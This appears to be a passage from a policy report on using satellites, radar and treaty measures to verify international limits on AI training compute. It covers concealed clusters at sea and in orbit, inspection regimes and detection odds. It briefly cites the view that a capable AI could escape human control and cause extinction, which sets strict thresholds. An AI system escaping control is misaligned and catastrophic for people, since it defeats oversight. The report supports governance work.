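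### How AI verification studies rate remote sensing

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements mostly give remote sensing a supporting role. Wasil and colleagues are among the more positive and call national technical means a valuable starting point. They assume that a state is trying to hide its data centre or training run. They think these methods could plausibly detect large infrastructure but would be weak against software violations and determined concealment. They recommend combining methods so that each covers the gaps in the others.

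Scher and Thiergart assume a well-resourced state that can train one model across many sites. In their example, the state divides 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. They argue that a state determined to violate an agreement could afford this even if it made training 30 per cent more expensive. They also think it could probably hide each site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with the use of thousands of chips for several months. It proposes six main layers of verification, including security features in the chips, devices attached to them, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, which includes signals interception. It puts satellite and aerial images among 15 supplementary methods that it considers too narrow or too easy to circumvent. This low rating therefore applies to images rather than to national technical means as a whole.

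Harack, Trager and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumptions, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They suppose that training across small sites loses little efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. They expect unilateral methods such as satellite imagery to show a country's investment in chips and power in broad terms, but consider them of limited use for checking computations.

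The clearest disagreement is about size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably track a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, while Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide one with 5,000. Both can be right only if the smallest detectable site is between those two sizes.

Aaron Scher is an author of three of the five studies, and Peter Barnett and Miles Brundage are each authors of two. This overlap makes the studies' agreement that remote sensing is insufficient on its own weaker evidence than five independent assessments would be. The ratings are expert judgements that have not been tested in a trial where analysts searched for hidden clusters.

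The ratings mostly concern sites on land, which analysts recognise by their substations, transmission lines and cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects underwater data centres to be hard to detect from satellite images and public information. It adds that few companies know how to build one, so people in those companies might reveal the project. Wasil and colleagues list the release of heat into a large body of water among the limits of remote sensing. Scher and Thiergart mention American naval reactors only to show that a state could power covert sites. None of these ratings covers a computing satellite.

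### Measures borrowed from treaties

Arms control treaties made remote sensing more accurate by requiring each side to help the other's observers. Each kind of help would reduce a different error:

| Measure | Possible form for computing | Error it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notification | Notice of launches, sailings and chip deliveries | Missing a facility or not knowing whose it is |
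| Distinguishing features | A minimum distance between computing satellites | Mistaking a training cluster for another kind |
| Non-interference | No jamming and no deliberate concealment | Missing a facility because a sensor was blocked |
| Displays | Stopping the chips while a thermal camera is in range | Counting power that does not go to computing |
| Declared power ratings | Solar cell efficiency, generator and cooling capacity | Misjudging the size of a cluster |

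Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and would have parties update a register of clusters at least every 90 days. The register would list locations, but a satellite or a drifting node has no fixed location, so parties would have to register an orbit or a hull number instead. States that subscribe to the voluntary 2002 Hague Code of Conduct already agree to announce space launches in advance. If the notices had to identify computing satellites, launching one without notice would be a violation, and nobody would need to prove what it was computing.

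SALT II's rules on visible differences worked best when the visible feature was related to the function. For AI, Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips so that the chips can answer text requests but can't efficiently train a large model together. On land, only an inspector could check the cables. In orbit, distance has a similar effect, because a single laser beam can carry data at the speeds Google's researchers want for joint training only up to about 300 km. Trackers could easily check a rule that computing satellites must stay farther apart than that.

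Such a rule would limit a ring at an altitude of 600 km to about 146 satellites at that spacing, which would supply 17.5 MW at 120 kW each. A company that planned tens of thousands of satellites would have good reason to object. The rule would also become ineffective if developers found ways to train with much slower links.

The non-interference clause in the MIRI draft, including its ban on deliberate concealment, comes from the ABM Treaty. The clause could protect tracking radars from jamming and imaging satellites from attack. It would do little about the features that make computing at sea and in orbit hard to observe, because most of them exist for ordinary engineering or commercial reasons. A barge releases heat into the sea because seawater is a cheap coolant, and operators encrypt traffic to protect their customers. The SALT I clause had the same weakness with covered shipyards.

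A display could separate computing from other uses of power, which is difficult to do from a distance. Suppose that a satellite's operator stopped the chips at an agreed time, and an observer's thermal camera showed the radiators cooling from 340 K to 250 K. The heat they shed would fall to

(250 ÷ 340)⁴ ≈ 29 per cent

of its earlier level, if the radiators absorbed little heat from outside. The other 71 per cent would have come from the chips. An operator could distort the result by switching off other equipment at the same time, or by running the chips below their usual load beforehand. The observer would therefore also want images taken without warning.

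Declared power ratings would help most with estimating a facility's size. An estimate of AI1's computing power from its 600 square metres of panels ranges from 97 to 221 kW, largely because the solar cells' efficiency could be anywhere from 18 to 30 per cent. If SpaceX truthfully declared an efficiency of 18 per cent, the range would shrink to 97 to 133 kW, and the margin of error would fall from a factor of 1.5 to less than 1.2.

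Observers would still need some way to check the declaration. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the United States and the Soviet Union estimated the size of each other's explosions from seismic waves. The estimates were uncertain by about a factor of two, partly because the rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada. The United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site and compared the result with its seismic readings, and the treaty took effect two years later. Similarly, inspectors could measure one computing satellite before launch and apply the result to every satellite of that design.

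Inspecting facilities already at sea or in orbit would be much harder. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A barge near a port could meet this condition, but a node in the middle of the Pacific probably could not, and no satellite could. If a party requested an inspection of a suspicious site, "the nation in which the site is present" would have 24 hours to grant access, but a site on the high seas is not in any nation. Scher and colleagues model this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers places under a state's "jurisdiction or control". That would include a ship that flies the state's flag.

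Alternatively, governments could ban clusters above the limit from places that inspectors can't reach. Observers would then only have to show that such a cluster existed, so one confirmed sighting would prove a violation, as with the missiles that the INF Treaty banned. The ban would end plans for large orbital data centres, and observers would still have trouble recognising chips on a satellite that had another function.

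### Is it enough to catch large violations?

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* offers a version of the Cold War standard of adequate verification. Monitoring is good enough if evasion is very likely to fail or too small to matter. The reasoning assumes that a state which cheats wants to stay in the agreement, so it has to avoid detection every time. Such a state will refrain when

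chance of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain.

Under this condition, monitors don't need to be certain of noticing a violation at any particular moment. If they had a 20 per cent chance each quarter of noticing a covert barge, the chance over two years of construction and use would be

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83 per cent,

provided that the quarters were independent. If the cost of exposure were much greater than the gain, 83 per cent would be a strong deterrent. But the barge could finish a banned run within days of starting up, so detections after that would deter only states that feared punishment more than they valued the model.

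Scher and colleagues set a stricter standard because they believe that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control and cause human extinction, so a single missed training run might do irreversible harm. Their limit is therefore as low as 16 H100-equivalents. Finding clusters that small depends on sales records, mandatory reporting and informants. Satellites are useful mainly for finding large clusters.

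The main argument that remote sensing is inadequate is that training could be split across many small sites. This argument is stronger on land and at sea than in orbit. Dividing 100,000 H100-equivalents among 20 sites on land makes each site harder to notice. At sea, small nodes would be among thousands of fishing boats and other vessels that broadcast no position. In orbit, the same 100,000 H100-equivalents would take between 700 and 1,700 AI1 satellites, and dividing that capacity further would only add objects for radars to count. The satellites could still go unnoticed in a much larger fleet of similar ones.

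Lowering the threshold also produces more false alarms. Roughly 7,000 to 11,000 vessels that are neither fishing nor visible in public tracking data are at sea at any time. If monitors questioned only 1 per cent of them, they would have 70 to 110 cases, while the MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every anomaly as cheating, but that the threat of detection will no longer deter cheating if the other side can blame every anomaly on a malfunction. It proposes agreeing in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or intent.

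The dispute therefore depends on how much computing a dangerous model requires. If it takes tens of thousands of H100-equivalents running for weeks, satellites and radars have a reasonable chance of detecting the facility before it finishes. If a few hundred are enough, a handful of wave-powered nodes could supply them, and remote sensing would probably miss the nodes. Nobody knows how much is required, and Scher and colleagues give this uncertainty as a reason for setting their limits low.

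### Who would have the sensors

The MIRI draft would let the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, and the agreement's technical body would have to pass all its information to both. The technical body would depend on member states for intelligence. Scher and colleagues write that requiring it to build a full intelligence capability would be unprecedented and seems unnecessary, because the parties would already have strong reasons to watch for violations. Challenge inspections would need a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own facilities. Other members would then have to rely on what the two chose to share.

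Commercial services have narrowed this inequality since 1972. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial images to find new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. A government with a modest budget could now buy radar and optical images, thermal images from SatVu, ship locations from Unseenlabs and satellite tracking from LeoLabs. It would still lack early-warning satellites, most means of intercepting communications, and the large staff needed to search the ocean without a tip.

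Buyers also depend on the sellers' governments. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been supplying through a government programme, including images from Maxar (now Vantor). A country that suspected an American company of running banned computing on its satellites might have to buy its evidence from another American company, which needs a licence from the same government.
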